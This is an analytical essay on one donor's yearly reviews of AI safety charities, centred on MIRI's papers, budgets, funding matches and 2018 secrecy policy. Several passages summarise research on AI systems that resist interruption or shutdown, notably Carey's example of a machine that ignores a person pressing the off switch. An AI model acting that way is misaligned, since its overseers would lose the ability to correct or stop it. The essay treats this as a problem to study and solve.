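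These two papers help explain why Larks thought better of MIRI than Open Philanthropy did. They were among the four written papers that Open Philanthropy sent to outside reviewers. It found the work it reviewed "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall, and compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Of Larks's three favourites, it considered only logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Two people reviewed the result after hearing a presentation, but no outside academic reviewed it. Larks may therefore have thought better of MIRI partly because he read better papers. But Open Philanthropy had help from specialists, while Larks was judging the mathematics as a non-expert.

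Larks described *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* as a guide to problems for new researchers. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* uses a simple model to support the argument that advanced AI would not leave humans alone by default. He called the paper "cute" but did not expect anyone to build on the model. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* treats values as concepts that grow out of basic experiences such as pain and hunger. He liked the idea but doubted it would lead to the right account of values.

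The paper from the MIRI-sponsored workshop formalized the intuition that a rational agent would not want to change its own goals. Larks noted that researchers at the Australian National University had produced a lot of good work, so they might well have written this paper without MIRI's workshop. He thought the White House submission was good but could not tell whether it had any effect, and the final report did not mention it.

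### Usefulness against replaceability

Larks's list of the year's most valuable work included one FHI project, a collaboration with DeepMind on how people could interrupt an AI system and change its behaviour. The research covered only interruptions during training and did not stop a system from predicting or trying to prevent them. This left Larks less sure than before that he understood its purpose, so he took its value partly on trust. He also praised FHI's work on inferring what people want from inconsistent behaviour, although it could not separate their values from their biases.

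MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and FHI about $1.4 million. FHI's budget also paid for research on other risks, so the difference in spending on AI safety was probably larger. Larks was more confident that FHI's work would be useful, because it addressed the problem more directly. But he thought that nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and that this work would be more vital than FHI's if MIRI was right.

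The table below uses invented figures to show how his three judgements combine. Expected value, in arbitrary units, is the chance that the work is useful, times the chance that nobody else would do it, times its value if useful.

| Illustrative figures | FHI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being useful | 40% | 20% |
| Chance that nobody else would do it | 70% | 90% |
| Value if useful | 100 | 100 |
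| Expected value | 28 | 18 |
| Spending ($ million) | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Expected value per $ million | 20 | 10 |

On these figures, FHI gives donors about twice as much for their money as MIRI does. Treating MIRI's work as completely irreplaceable would raise its result only from about 10 to 11. MIRI would come out slightly ahead if the chance that nobody else would do FHI's work were 30 percent instead of 70, because FHI's result would then fall to about 9. But Larks thought FHI was "already pretty irreplaceable", so MIRI's low replaceability could not help it much in the comparison.

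MIRI would equal FHI in the table only if its work, if useful, were nearly twice as valuable as FHI's. Larks's preference for MIRI therefore makes most sense if he gave a lot of weight to the possibility that its research was vital, which was one of the hardest claims for a donor to check.

The table shows averages, but a new donation would mostly help MIRI hire. Its recent hiring was encouraging, because Scott Garrabrant, who developed logical induction, and Andrew Critch had both joined since August 2015. Larks noted that the best work at MIRI and FHI came from people other than the founders, and he took this as a sign that the organizations could grow. MIRI also needed money. Its autumn fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target, though later donations made up the difference by late December.

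### Reservations about MIRI

Larks thought it quite likely that general AI would arrive by a route that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for example if the answer was "just to add enough layers to your neural net". Similarly, Open Philanthropy's advisors strongly agreed that the agent foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

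In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would also work on problems closer to current machine learning. Larks saw that this could help if AI developed in that way, but called the move "possibly a mistake" because the new problems were easier for ordinary machine learning researchers to take on and seemed to lie outside MIRI's expertise. MIRI therefore risked losing the advantage of doing research that nobody else would. Larks conceded that machine learning researchers had mostly not worked on these problems, and that it was too early to expect results.

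Larks was also concerned about MIRI's reputation. Its lead researcher advised and partly owned a start-up that explained mathematics, and MIRI had paid him to write about AI risk for the start-up's platform. He had also published a short e-book that Larks found "very funny but somewhat pornographic". Larks thought this probably did not help MIRI look like a serious research institution. Open Philanthropy complained more broadly that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk. This matters because MIRI's research can reduce risk only if the people who build AI systems take it seriously.

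Larks mentioned that a former employee had stolen a large sum from MIRI in 2009, but he gave this little weight. He was more likely to have heard of past trouble at organizations he knew well, so counting the theft against MIRI would have penalized it for being familiar to him.

### The decision and the replies

Larks complained that earlier assessments, including Open Philanthropy's, did little to help donors choose between charities. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, had explained why he gave to MIRI. Larks thought this revealed little about whether MIRI was better than FHI, because it would have been inappropriate for Cotton-Barratt to donate to his employer.

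Larks wrote his donation decision in encoded text. He decided to donate to both MIRI and FHI, giving somewhat more to MIRI, and to make a smaller donation to GCRI. He did not state the amounts. He added that all the organizations he had reviewed seemed to be doing good work.

The dozen comments under the review on the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly grateful. One reader, who was more pessimistic about AI risk, disputed Larks's opposition to public outreach and argued that success would require much of the population to understand the danger. Another suggested adding the Foundational Research Institute and confirmed when asked that he worked there. Nobody challenged Larks's reading of MIRI's papers or his decision to put MIRI ahead of FHI.

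## The 2017 review: fewer finished papers and a first warning about legibility

Larks published his second review on December 20, 2017. He discussed six MIRI papers, down from eight the year before, and thought three of them mainly explained earlier work. He thought none was as important as *Logical Induction*, the 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. MIRI had also posted results as informal notes on a web forum, but Larks would not credit these until someone turned them into papers. He warned that MIRI might produce a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside".

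MIRI told donors that it would spend about $1.9 million in 2017, and it spent just under $2.1 million, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). In 2016, Larks had worried that MIRI's move towards machine learning was possibly a mistake. That worry had faded by 2017, because nearly all the research he saw that year was still the abstract kind that nobody else would do. MIRI later confirmed that it had cut back the machine learning agenda, which had proved less tractable than its other work, and that the researchers on it had left for other projects.

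### Three new papers

Andrew Critch's *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* is about two parties who must agree on what a single AI system should pursue. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient agreement gives each party's goals a fixed weight. Critch showed that if their beliefs differ, the weights have to shift over time towards whichever party made the better predictions.

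Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 20 percent chance. They could agree that the AI will divide its effort equally between them, or that it will work only for Alice if it rains and only for Bob if it doesn't. Under the second deal, each expects to get 80 percent of its effort instead of 50, so both prefer it. If it rains, the AI ignores Bob from then on.

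Larks called this "a neat paper" but took its conclusion as a reason to reject its assumption that both parties judge the deal by their present beliefs. If the AI was going to know more than he did, he would want it to use that knowledge to promote his values, rather than decide that he was "a moron with a bad world model" and ignore him. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work Larks also reviewed, replied that the result is intuitive if you think of the AI as a bet between people who each consider the other's belief foolish. The two views are compatible, because the theorem describes people who are sure of their beliefs, and someone who expects the AI to correct his beliefs has no reason to make the bet.

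Kosoy's own paper, *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, takes a different approach to the problem that *Logical Induction* addresses. Her estimators are fast programs, and no other fast program can achieve a noticeably lower average squared error. Larks reported that several results from ordinary probability theory also hold for these estimates. The work seemed impressive to him, but he "didn't really understand it".

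Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* responded to researchers at CHAI. They had shown that a machine unsure of what people want may have a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of their wishes. Carey argued that this reason can disappear if the machine's beliefs about human values are badly wrong.

Suppose a person presses the off switch 99 percent of the time when a plan is harmful and 1 percent of the time when it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, a machine that initially assigned a 1 percent chance of harm should raise its estimate to 50 percent when the person presses the switch. But if its designers overlooked that kind of harm, the machine's estimate starts at zero and stays there however often the person presses.

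Larks agreed that designers would probably make such mistakes, but he was not sure how much Carey's examples added. The people in the examples choose wrongly by accident less than 1 percent of the time, so Larks thought the AI should treat a shutdown command as very strong evidence, but the AI seemed "to simply ignore it". Carey replied that the examples were meant to show this, since a system can learn only about the possibilities its designers have allowed for, but he conceded that he could have presented the argument better. Carey was right about the logic, and the exchange was possible because he had set out his assumptions in a paper that a non-specialist could question.

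### Explanations of earlier work

The other three papers earned less credit. One was a shorter account of *Logical Induction*. Another, *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposed that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, so exact copies of such an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

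*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, applies this theory to an old puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in the city where Death has predicted he will be. He can stay or go to Aleppo, but whichever he plans to do, he wishes he were doing the other. Under Soares and Levinstein's theory, he should stay and save the cost of the journey, because Death will have predicted his choice either way.

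Larks thought MIRI had published most of these ideas before. He considered clearer explanations less impressive than new results but still useful, especially since *Logical Induction* was "a little dense". MIRI later listed *Functional Decision Theory* among its "introductory resources" for 2017, so it seems to have also seen that paper mostly as an explanation of earlier ideas.

Larks also praised some of Yudkowsky's popular writing. He was convinced by the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argues that there might be no clear signal even when such AI is imminent. He thought the book *Inadequate Equilibria* was good too, though only loosely related to AI safety. Arbital, the start-up whose ties to MIRI had worried Larks in 2016, had since failed, and he was confused that Yudkowsky still spent any time on it.

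### Agents that model one another

Larks asked MIRI for its top achievements of the year. MIRI pointed him to its work on agentfoundations.org, a research forum, and especially to three posts about agents that can model each other.

The problem comes from Scott Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017). Each agent observes one other agent and then takes an action, such as cooperating, with some probability. Its policy gives this probability for every possible opponent. Garrabrant considered only continuous policies, in which a small change in the opponent causes a small change in the probability. He asked whether a collection of agents could contain an agent for every such policy. In mathematical terms, he wanted a space X and a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to the numbers between 0 and 1.

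Garrabrant left open whether this is possible. The usual proof of impossibility relies on a contrarian, an agent that does the opposite of whatever its opponent does when the opponent meets its own copy. If agents could only cooperate or defect, a contrarian would contradict itself on meeting its own copy. The proof fails if agents can randomize. A contrarian then cooperates with probability 1 − p against an opponent that cooperates with its own copy with probability p. When a contrarian meets its own copy, p must equal 1 − p, so it cooperates half the time and there is no contradiction.

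In October Garrabrant posed a stronger version. A solution to it would include a perfect FairBot, an agent that cooperates with every opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with it. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017), posted at the end of November, answered both versions "in spirit" but left the original questions open. It replaces continuous policies with policies that a program can compute using a reflective oracle, the imaginary device used in the 2016 paper on players who predict one another. MIRI claimed only to have solved "a version" of the problem, while Larks wrote that the posts posed a problem and solved it.

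### Whether forum posts should count

Larks considered the forum posts "work in progress", and he credited most organizations only for finished work. He acknowledged that MIRI could object "with some justification" that academic publishing is very inefficient and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities cannot. The forum was quick, since Garrabrant's question and a partial answer appeared there within eight months.

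Larks wanted MIRI to write up its results as papers and post them in a public archive, even if they were not peer reviewed. Without such papers, he thought, outsiders would find the results extremely hard to evaluate, which was bad for potential funders and for people who wanted to enter the field.

The discussion under the posts supports both sides. Readers of Garrabrant's post proposed solutions, found mistakes in them and questioned his assumptions. One pointed out that an agent with a continuous policy cannot play even matching pennies perfectly, because the best move switches abruptly when the opponent becomes slightly more likely to choose heads than tails. This was real scrutiny, but a donor would have had to follow a long technical argument to learn what anyone had established. A reader of the November post asked why it used a new name for a property that already had a standard one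 in the theory of computation, and the author agreed that it was the same property. A paper that used the standard name would have been easier for outside mathematicians to find and judge.

Larks took the posts as evidence that MIRI was still doing research. Informal writing could also change his mind when he understood it. In the same review, he praised Paul Christiano's blog and said he now considered Christiano's approach to training safe AI promising, partly because related practical papers had appeared.

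### A down year or a faster one

Larks pointed out that 2017 was "something of a 'down year'" after 2016 if donors counted only MIRI's published papers. If they also counted its forum posts, MIRI would look much more productive, and its research might even be accelerating.

MIRI later scored its own public research on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. It had forecast its 2017 scores in March of that year.

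| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent models a world that contains it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Delegating to a trustworthy successor or AI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

These scores account for forum posts and still show no acceleration. Progress fell sharply in the area that includes logical induction and stayed level in the other two. However, the scores cover only public work, and MIRI disclosed in 2018 that it had been withholding more of its results since early 2017, so some of the apparent decline may reflect research that outsiders couldn't see.

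Larks could not use the scores because MIRI published them eleven months after his review. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Evaluation*, his review for 2016, he had asked every organization to publish a short account each December of its goals for the coming year and how well it had met its previous ones. If MIRI's account had been ready in time, donors would have known that MIRI did not consider 2017 an especially productive year for its public research.

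### Logical Induction counts only once

*Logical Induction* was a large part of Larks's case for MIRI in 2016, and an expert's favourable review of it helped MIRI win a $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Larks noted the grant but gave the paper no further credit, because he was reviewing the last twelve months and MIRI could not be credited "for the same work two years running".

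This is sensible accounting, because Larks compared each year's research with that year's budget, and counting a paper twice would have made MIRI look more productive than it was. But a yearly comparison puts research that produces rare, large results at a disadvantage. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year and produces one result worth 12 units every third year. Over three years it averages 2 units per $1 million, but an annual reviewer would see 6 units per $1 million in one year and nothing in the other two.

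A donor is also paying for future research, and a strong result from 2016 was still evidence in 2017 of what MIRI's researchers could do. After the favourable review, Open Philanthropy thought there was a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It added that it would not usually make a comparable grant based on one such review alone.

### What Open Philanthropy's money meant for small donors

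Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Larks saw three ways to interpret this. Donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's process could take the grant as a sign of quality. They could also see the policy as a one-to-one match, since each dollar they gave might allow Open Philanthropy to give another. But if MIRI's returns diminished as its budget grew into the millions, a large grant made further donations less valuable.

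The expert's favourable judgement gave Larks, who was not an expert, some evidence of quality. But it mostly concerned *Logical Induction*, which Larks had already praised, and Open Philanthropy remained sceptical.

The idea of a match had some basis. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and the grant was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would also consider giving more if MIRI could use the money well and found more outside support.

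Larks warned of "game-theoretic problems" with treating this as a match but did not explain them. One is that a large funder may respond to other donations in different ways. For example, Open Philanthropy and other donors might each give MIRI $1.25 million, and the other donors might then add $100,000. If Open Philanthropy always provides exactly half, it adds $100,000 too, and MIRI gains $200,000. If it wants MIRI to receive $2.5 million in total, it gives $100,000 less, and MIRI gains nothing. If its grant is fixed, MIRI gains only the other donors' $100,000.

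When Larks gave up the reviews after six years, he thought that small donations to large organizations with major backers were by then almost entirely replacing money the backers would have given. The field had far more money by then than in 2017, so his view does not settle how Open Philanthropy would have reacted to a donation in 2017. But even in 2017, small donations probably did not lead it to give much more. MIRI raised about $5.85 million that year, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million and other donors gave roughly $4.6 million.

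On diminishing returns, MIRI (2017) argued that the amount of money it could use would grow with the number of researchers and engineers it hired. It planned to add about ten research staff in two years and expected its budget to reach $3.5 million in 2019. It had previously planned to level off at $3–4 million. Hiring was again the weak point. In April MIRI had predicted it would spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017, but by December it expected to spend less because more researchers had left than it had expected.

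MIRI itself suggested that this might be "a better year than usual" for its long-time supporters to fund other projects, although it knew of none where extra money would do more good. Its December fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target. MIRI later reported that its unexpected fundraising success in 2017 had helped it recruit and let it pursue its growth plans with much more confidence.

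Larks mentioned another match, of $1 million, that was available for MIRI but not for the other AI safety organizations. He called it only "somewhat plausibly" genuine, since a match adds money only if the matching donors would not have given it anyway. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) explains that three professional poker players had offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organizations. MIRI's share was limited to $300,000. Donors used this up within two weeks, and none was left by December 27, a week after the review appeared.

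### GCRI on $117,000

GCRI spent about $117,000 in 2017, less than the year before because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had apparently ended. Larks found this "shockingly low considering their productivity". He discussed six new GCRI publications, the same number as for MIRI. The most ambitious was Seth Baum's survey of all the projects trying to build general AI. Larks found it very informative but wanted it to distinguish better between serious and minor contenders. He was less convinced by Baum's proposal to reconcile people worried about present-day AI with those worried about future AI. Two of the other publications were general introductions.

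MIRI spent about 16 times as much as GCRI, compared with about ten times in 2016. With six publications each, that was about $317,000 per publication for MIRI and $20,000 for GCRI. The comparison is crude, because a new theorem is not equivalent to an introductory chapter, and MIRI's budget also paid for the forum research and its new engineers. Still, MIRI's research now had to be worth considerably more, relative to GCRI's, to justify the same donation. MIRI's research was also harder to judge than the year before.

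Larks decided to make "significant donations" to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts. AI Impacts had a budget of about $60,000 and had surveyed hundreds of AI researchers on when machines would outperform people. Larks called MIRI's research "a long-shot bet" on the organization's view of how AI would develop, but said it was basically irreplaceable if that view was correct.

One reader objected that, because only MIRI had a match available, donors should give everything to MIRI now and everything to GCRI next time. If a donor gives $1,000 a year and the match lasts one year, splitting the money equally both times brings MIRI $1,500 and GCRI $1,000, while the reader's plan brings MIRI $2,000 and GCRI the same $1,000. But GCRI would wait a year for its money, and CSER's director commented under the review that he believed GCRI was working with very short funding horizons.

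The 2017 verdict is hard to compare with the previous one because FHI asked to be left out. In 2016 Larks had put MIRI only slightly ahead of FHI and donated to both, with a smaller gift to GCRI. In 2017 FHI had what he called an "impressive list of publications", while MIRI appeared to have a weaker year, so FHI might well have overtaken it. CHAI was not looking for money either. Larks therefore recommended MIRI again without comparing it with either of its strongest rivals in technical research, and his larger gift to GCRI may be due partly to FHI's absence and partly to GCRI's own work.

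## The 2018 review: MIRI stops publishing and loses the recommendation

On November 22, 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. A year earlier, Larks had warned that MIRI's work was becoming hard to judge from outside and had asked for more papers. In his third review, in December 2018, he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year. He had donated to MIRI for many years but decided to give to CHAI and GCRI instead.

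### What MIRI kept private

MIRI called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares and other MIRI staff (2018) explained that results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

Much of the hidden work belonged to a new research programme, which MIRI had been building up for two years alongside agent foundations. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas about intelligent systems. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps until it performs well. The resulting networks are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but produce systems people could understand, even if it was slower. Soares said the team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming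 language with close ties to mathematical logic, but he gave no technical details.

The policy's scope was not entirely clear. Soares applied it to most of MIRI's research, while the later fundraising announcement linked it to the new programme. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI's secret research would be largely in addition to its existing work. He now thought all its programmes had become essentially secret, which was somewhat overstated because MIRI's researchers were still posting results on agent foundations.

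Soares gave donors one clue about the rest, writing that people who were not excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Donors who had admired the earlier research therefore had some reason to be optimistic about the new work. But MIRI was known for its theorems, and it was now hiring engineers to build software.

### MIRI's reasons

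Soares described the goal of MIRI's research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. At ten, he was puzzled that infinity plus 8 is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. By 20 he was no longer confused, because mathematicians since 1700 had worked out better concepts that he could simply learn. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about ideas such as "optimization" before anyone built an AI system that depended on them.

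One reason for secrecy was that MIRI's results might be information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. Soares illustrated this with two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces a single number with a lower and an upper bound, so if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This protects against rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so publishing it would not speed up AI. Probability theory does not recognize images by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that do. Soares thought MIRI's results might resemble either example and that it was very hard to tell in advance which. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

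He acknowledged that this danger is smaller if general AI is close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if little time was left.

MIRI also meant secrecy to help researchers think freely. Soares reported that many avoided ideas whose possible dangers they had not yet considered. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would not be shared, researchers said they thought more freely and brainstormed further. These were participants' impressions, and Soares did not compare what the open and closed sessions had produced. The argument requires only that researchers can have an idea first and decide later whether it is safe to publish, not that any particular result be dangerous.

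Soares also wanted MIRI to spend its time on research instead of explaining half-formed ideas, which he doubted would help many people. He compared MIRI's notes to the hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams in which Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for those. Donors, however, must decide whether to fund research before its results have been condensed in this way.

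Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, would get less feedback from outsiders and would be less useful to other people working on the same problems. Fundraising would also be harder, because prospective donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but the policy now seemed workable, partly because donations in 2017 had left MIRI less short of money.

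### What MIRI told donors

In its fundraising announcement, MIRI (2018) estimated that it would spend $4.8 million in 2019, up from $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017. It had about a year and a half of reserves, or roughly $7.2 million at the 2019 rate. MIRI aimed to raise enough each year to pay for the next. By November 25 it had raised about $4.3 million, so it needed another $500,000 to cover its 2019 estimate, or another $1.2 million to cover the top of its estimated range, $5.5 million.

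MIRI also explained how it had used the unexpected donations of 2017. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists during 2018, which led to one full-time hire and about ten promising candidates. It also raised some salaries, expanded its summer internships and recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. But it had so far added two of the ten research staff it hoped to hire in 2018 and 2019. Donors could see from this that MIRI had ways to spend more money, but they could not see what research the money had produced.

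### What Larks could still read

Larks discussed four pieces of writing under MIRI. The longest was *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they reason about, unlike a chess program, which stands outside the board. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against one another. Larks found the series "very intuitive" but thought that little of it would be new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible writing.

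The second was an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Christiano proposed building capable AI in stages. Copies of a weaker system work together on a problem that none of them could solve alone, a new system learns to match the group, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky objected that a group of trustworthy systems may not be trustworthy as a whole, and that any loss would compound with each stage. (If each stage preserved 99 percent of what makes the system safe, only 37 percent would be left after a hundred stages.) He also thought that some problems need one long chain of reasoning, which extra copies cannot replace, and that the method would need far too much human input. Larks found the exchange interesting but not very clear.

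The other two were expository. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* is a dialogue set in a world where people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. It defends MIRI's indirect approach. Larks enjoyed it but wasn't sure it would convince outsiders. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* explains a result by Sam Eisenstat about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Larks called the piece very accessible.

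MIRI's fundraising announcement listed several more results on agent foundations, including Eisenstat's and Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Elsewhere in his review, Larks discussed a paper on this subject by Garrabrant and David Manheim, which he thought clarified an important topic but wasn't a deep mathematical result. "Essentially nothing" was therefore a little harsh, but MIRI called the listed results "relatively small" compared with two papers it had not yet finished. One of these appeared in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

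### The donor's dilemma

Larks found the policy "very awkward to deal with". His difficulty rests on five premises.

1. Some safety research might help people build dangerous AI, and its authors should not publish it.
2. Outside donors judge research mainly by reading it.
3. If donors refuse to fund research they cannot read, researchers who need money have a reason to publish things they should keep private.
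4. If donors fund unseen research because the researchers call it important, people with nothing to show can make the same claim.
5. Silence looks the same whatever the reason for it.

Larks thought MIRI was in exactly the sort of situation in which extreme secrecy might be necessary, and that if someone had to do secret research to save the world, it was not clear that anyone was much better placed. But he could think of other explanations for MIRI's silence. It might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, its staff might enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something wrong and not want to get caught.

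The third premise is weaker for MIRI than for most organizations. MIRI had enough money for a year and a half and had expected and accepted the loss of some donations, so small donors' refusal to give was unlikely to push it into publishing something dangerous. The same refusal would put far more pressure on a group with only three months' money left, and other groups might learn from MIRI's experience that secrecy loses donations.

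The second premise also needs some qualification, because most donors could not judge MIRI's research even when they could read it. Soares conceded that the case for the new work rested mainly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. But publication still helps donors who can't follow the mathematics, because an expert may check it for them, as one had done with *Logical Induction*.

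### How little a silent year reveals

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when a research group becomes secretive. Suppose a donor initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the group's work is worth funding, then waits to see whether it publishes an impressive result.

| Illustrative figures | Publishes by default | Private by default |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good group publishes an impressive result in a given year | 60% | 5% |
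| Chance that a weak group does | 10% | 2% |
| Donor's estimate after an impressive result | 86% | 71% |
| Donor's estimate after one year without one | 31% | 49% |
| Donor's estimate after five years without one | 2% | 46% |

The estimates come from counting groups. Among 100 good and 100 weak groups that publish by default, 40 good ones and 90 weak ones show no impressive result in a year, so 40 of those 130, or 31 percent, are good. If the groups are private by default, 95 good ones and 98 weak ones show no impressive result, so the good share is still 49 percent.

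A silent year is therefore poor evidence that a secretive group is doing badly, but its donors also learn almost nothing over time. After five years, a donor to an open group would know it was probably weak, while a donor to a secretive one would have barely changed their original guess.

The decision to become secretive might itself be evidence of a group's quality. If weak groups were twice as likely as good ones to adopt such a policy, a donor who thought a group had a 50 percent chance of being good would lower that estimate to 33 percent when the group announced the policy. But a group that had discovered something dangerous would also have a strong reason to become secretive, and outsiders had few similar cases from which to learn whether weak or good groups do this more often.

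### Why refuse if the estimate barely changes?

Larks argued in 2018 that a group's own assurance that its work is valuable cannot justify a donation, "because of the risk of abuse". He did not argue that MIRI's research had become worse. His objection applied even if MIRI had been worth funding in 2017 and its silence revealed almost nothing.

This makes most sense as a rule for dealing with many organizations over many years. A donor who accepts secrecy from MIRI has to explain why the next secretive group should not get money too, and less scrupulous people will notice that secrecy doesn't stop donations. Larks was also advising strangers, who in earlier years could read the papers he praised and disagree with him. If he had recommended MIRI's unseen research, they could only have taken his word for it.

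Donors to an open group can also correct their mistakes. Suppose a donor plans to give $1,000 a year for five years to a group that has a 50 percent chance of being worthless. If one year of published work is enough to show whether the group is worthless, the donor can stop after the first $1,000, so the expected waste is $500. If the group publishes nothing, the donor keeps giving and the expected waste is $2,500. The secretive group is therefore a worse choice, even though both looked equally good at the start.

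An old estimate becomes less reliable as staff and projects change. MIRI's new programme differed enough from its mathematical work that a donor could not assume it would go equally well. Larks also credited each result only once, so a year without visible results earned MIRI almost no credit, whatever it had done before.

Larks also worried that, even if the secret research was excellent, hiding the best work would make AI safety look unproductive and unattractive to new researchers.

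### Three ways to trust unseen research

Larks considered whether donors could trust the researchers' character. He thought they could if the researchers were "impeccably deontologically moral people" whose moral code donors understood. Such people keep to rules, such as not deceiving others, even when they expect to do more good by breaking them. Without such rules, staff who think humanity's survival is at stake could easily convince themselves that misleading donors was justified. Larks did not think MIRI met this standard, but added that many other organizations didn't either. Honesty would not solve the whole problem, since honest researchers can still be wrong about the value of their work.

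Major donors could also read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else. This was more promising because a competent reader might notice that the research had failed or that the researchers were fooling themselves. Larks wrote that if MIRI was doing this, it had not told him.

But such readers would have been hard to find, as Open Philanthropy had discovered when it assessed MIRI's published work. Small donors would also have had to trust the reader's judgement without seeing the reasons for it, as they already did with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI. When someone asked about the expert review behind that grant, a staff member said they did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

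Finally, Larks wondered whether donors could rely on MIRI's employees to report wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas. Such reporting might deter fraud, but it would do little about mistaken research. MIRI still looked for recruits with similar taste in research, so they were likely to share its assumptions, and an employee who believed a worthless project was important would have nothing to report.

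Larks's plan to reward individual researchers for work they had already done suggests a fourth remedy. Donors could pay for MIRI's results after it released them, since MIRI had other money to fund its work in the meantime. But some results might stay private forever, and donors could not reward those. Larks knew of at least one thing that MIRI had decided not to publish in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as he knew, it had never come out, and he thought MIRI might even have forgotten it.

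### How readers responded

MIRI's policy had already attracted comments in November, when Rob Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ben Pace found MIRI's argument about focus convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited three years of isolated work with giving him confidence in his own approach. Pace thought the policy was "a very bad strategy" for building up the field, but that it made sense for an organization concerned only with research. David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing some threats in public so as not to give bad actors ideas. He agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback.

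Other readers were more worried about people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that future researchers were learning the subject from MIRI's publications, and suggested that MIRI post even rough notes once it was confident they were safe. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew, although he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Another reader welcomed some duplication, suggesting that independent AI safety teams could catch one another's errors. He compared this to NASA, which he said has three teams write the same software independently because they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

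Neither these readers nor the commenters on Larks's review on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how donors should judge MIRI. The comments there were mostly about other organizations, reserves and ways of keeping up with research. Larks also posted the review on LessWrong on December 18, where it has 26 comments according to GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative interface to that forum.

One researcher whose work MIRI funded replied to Larks about secrecy. The researcher agreed that it was fair to judge organizations only by their public output but denied that a policy of nondisclosure should disqualify them. Private research would then be like management costs, which do not benefit anyone directly but may be worth paying if the organization achieves enough overall. This is a good way to avoid judging the unseen work. It would not have helped MIRI much in 2018, because MIRI's public output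 was small and its budget was large. But MIRI could still be recommended in a year when it published something excellent alongside its secret research, which an outright refusal would rule out.

### Secrecy, money and the decision

Larks again encoded his decision. He praised MIRI's past work as groundbreaking and hard to replace, but wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate to MIRI that year "given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other organization, except perhaps FHI.

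MIRI's reserves alone would hardly have ruled it out. Larks estimated that CHAI had about two years' money, compared with MIRI's 18 months, and he still decided to donate to CHAI. He also came to think that 18 months might be a reasonable limit.

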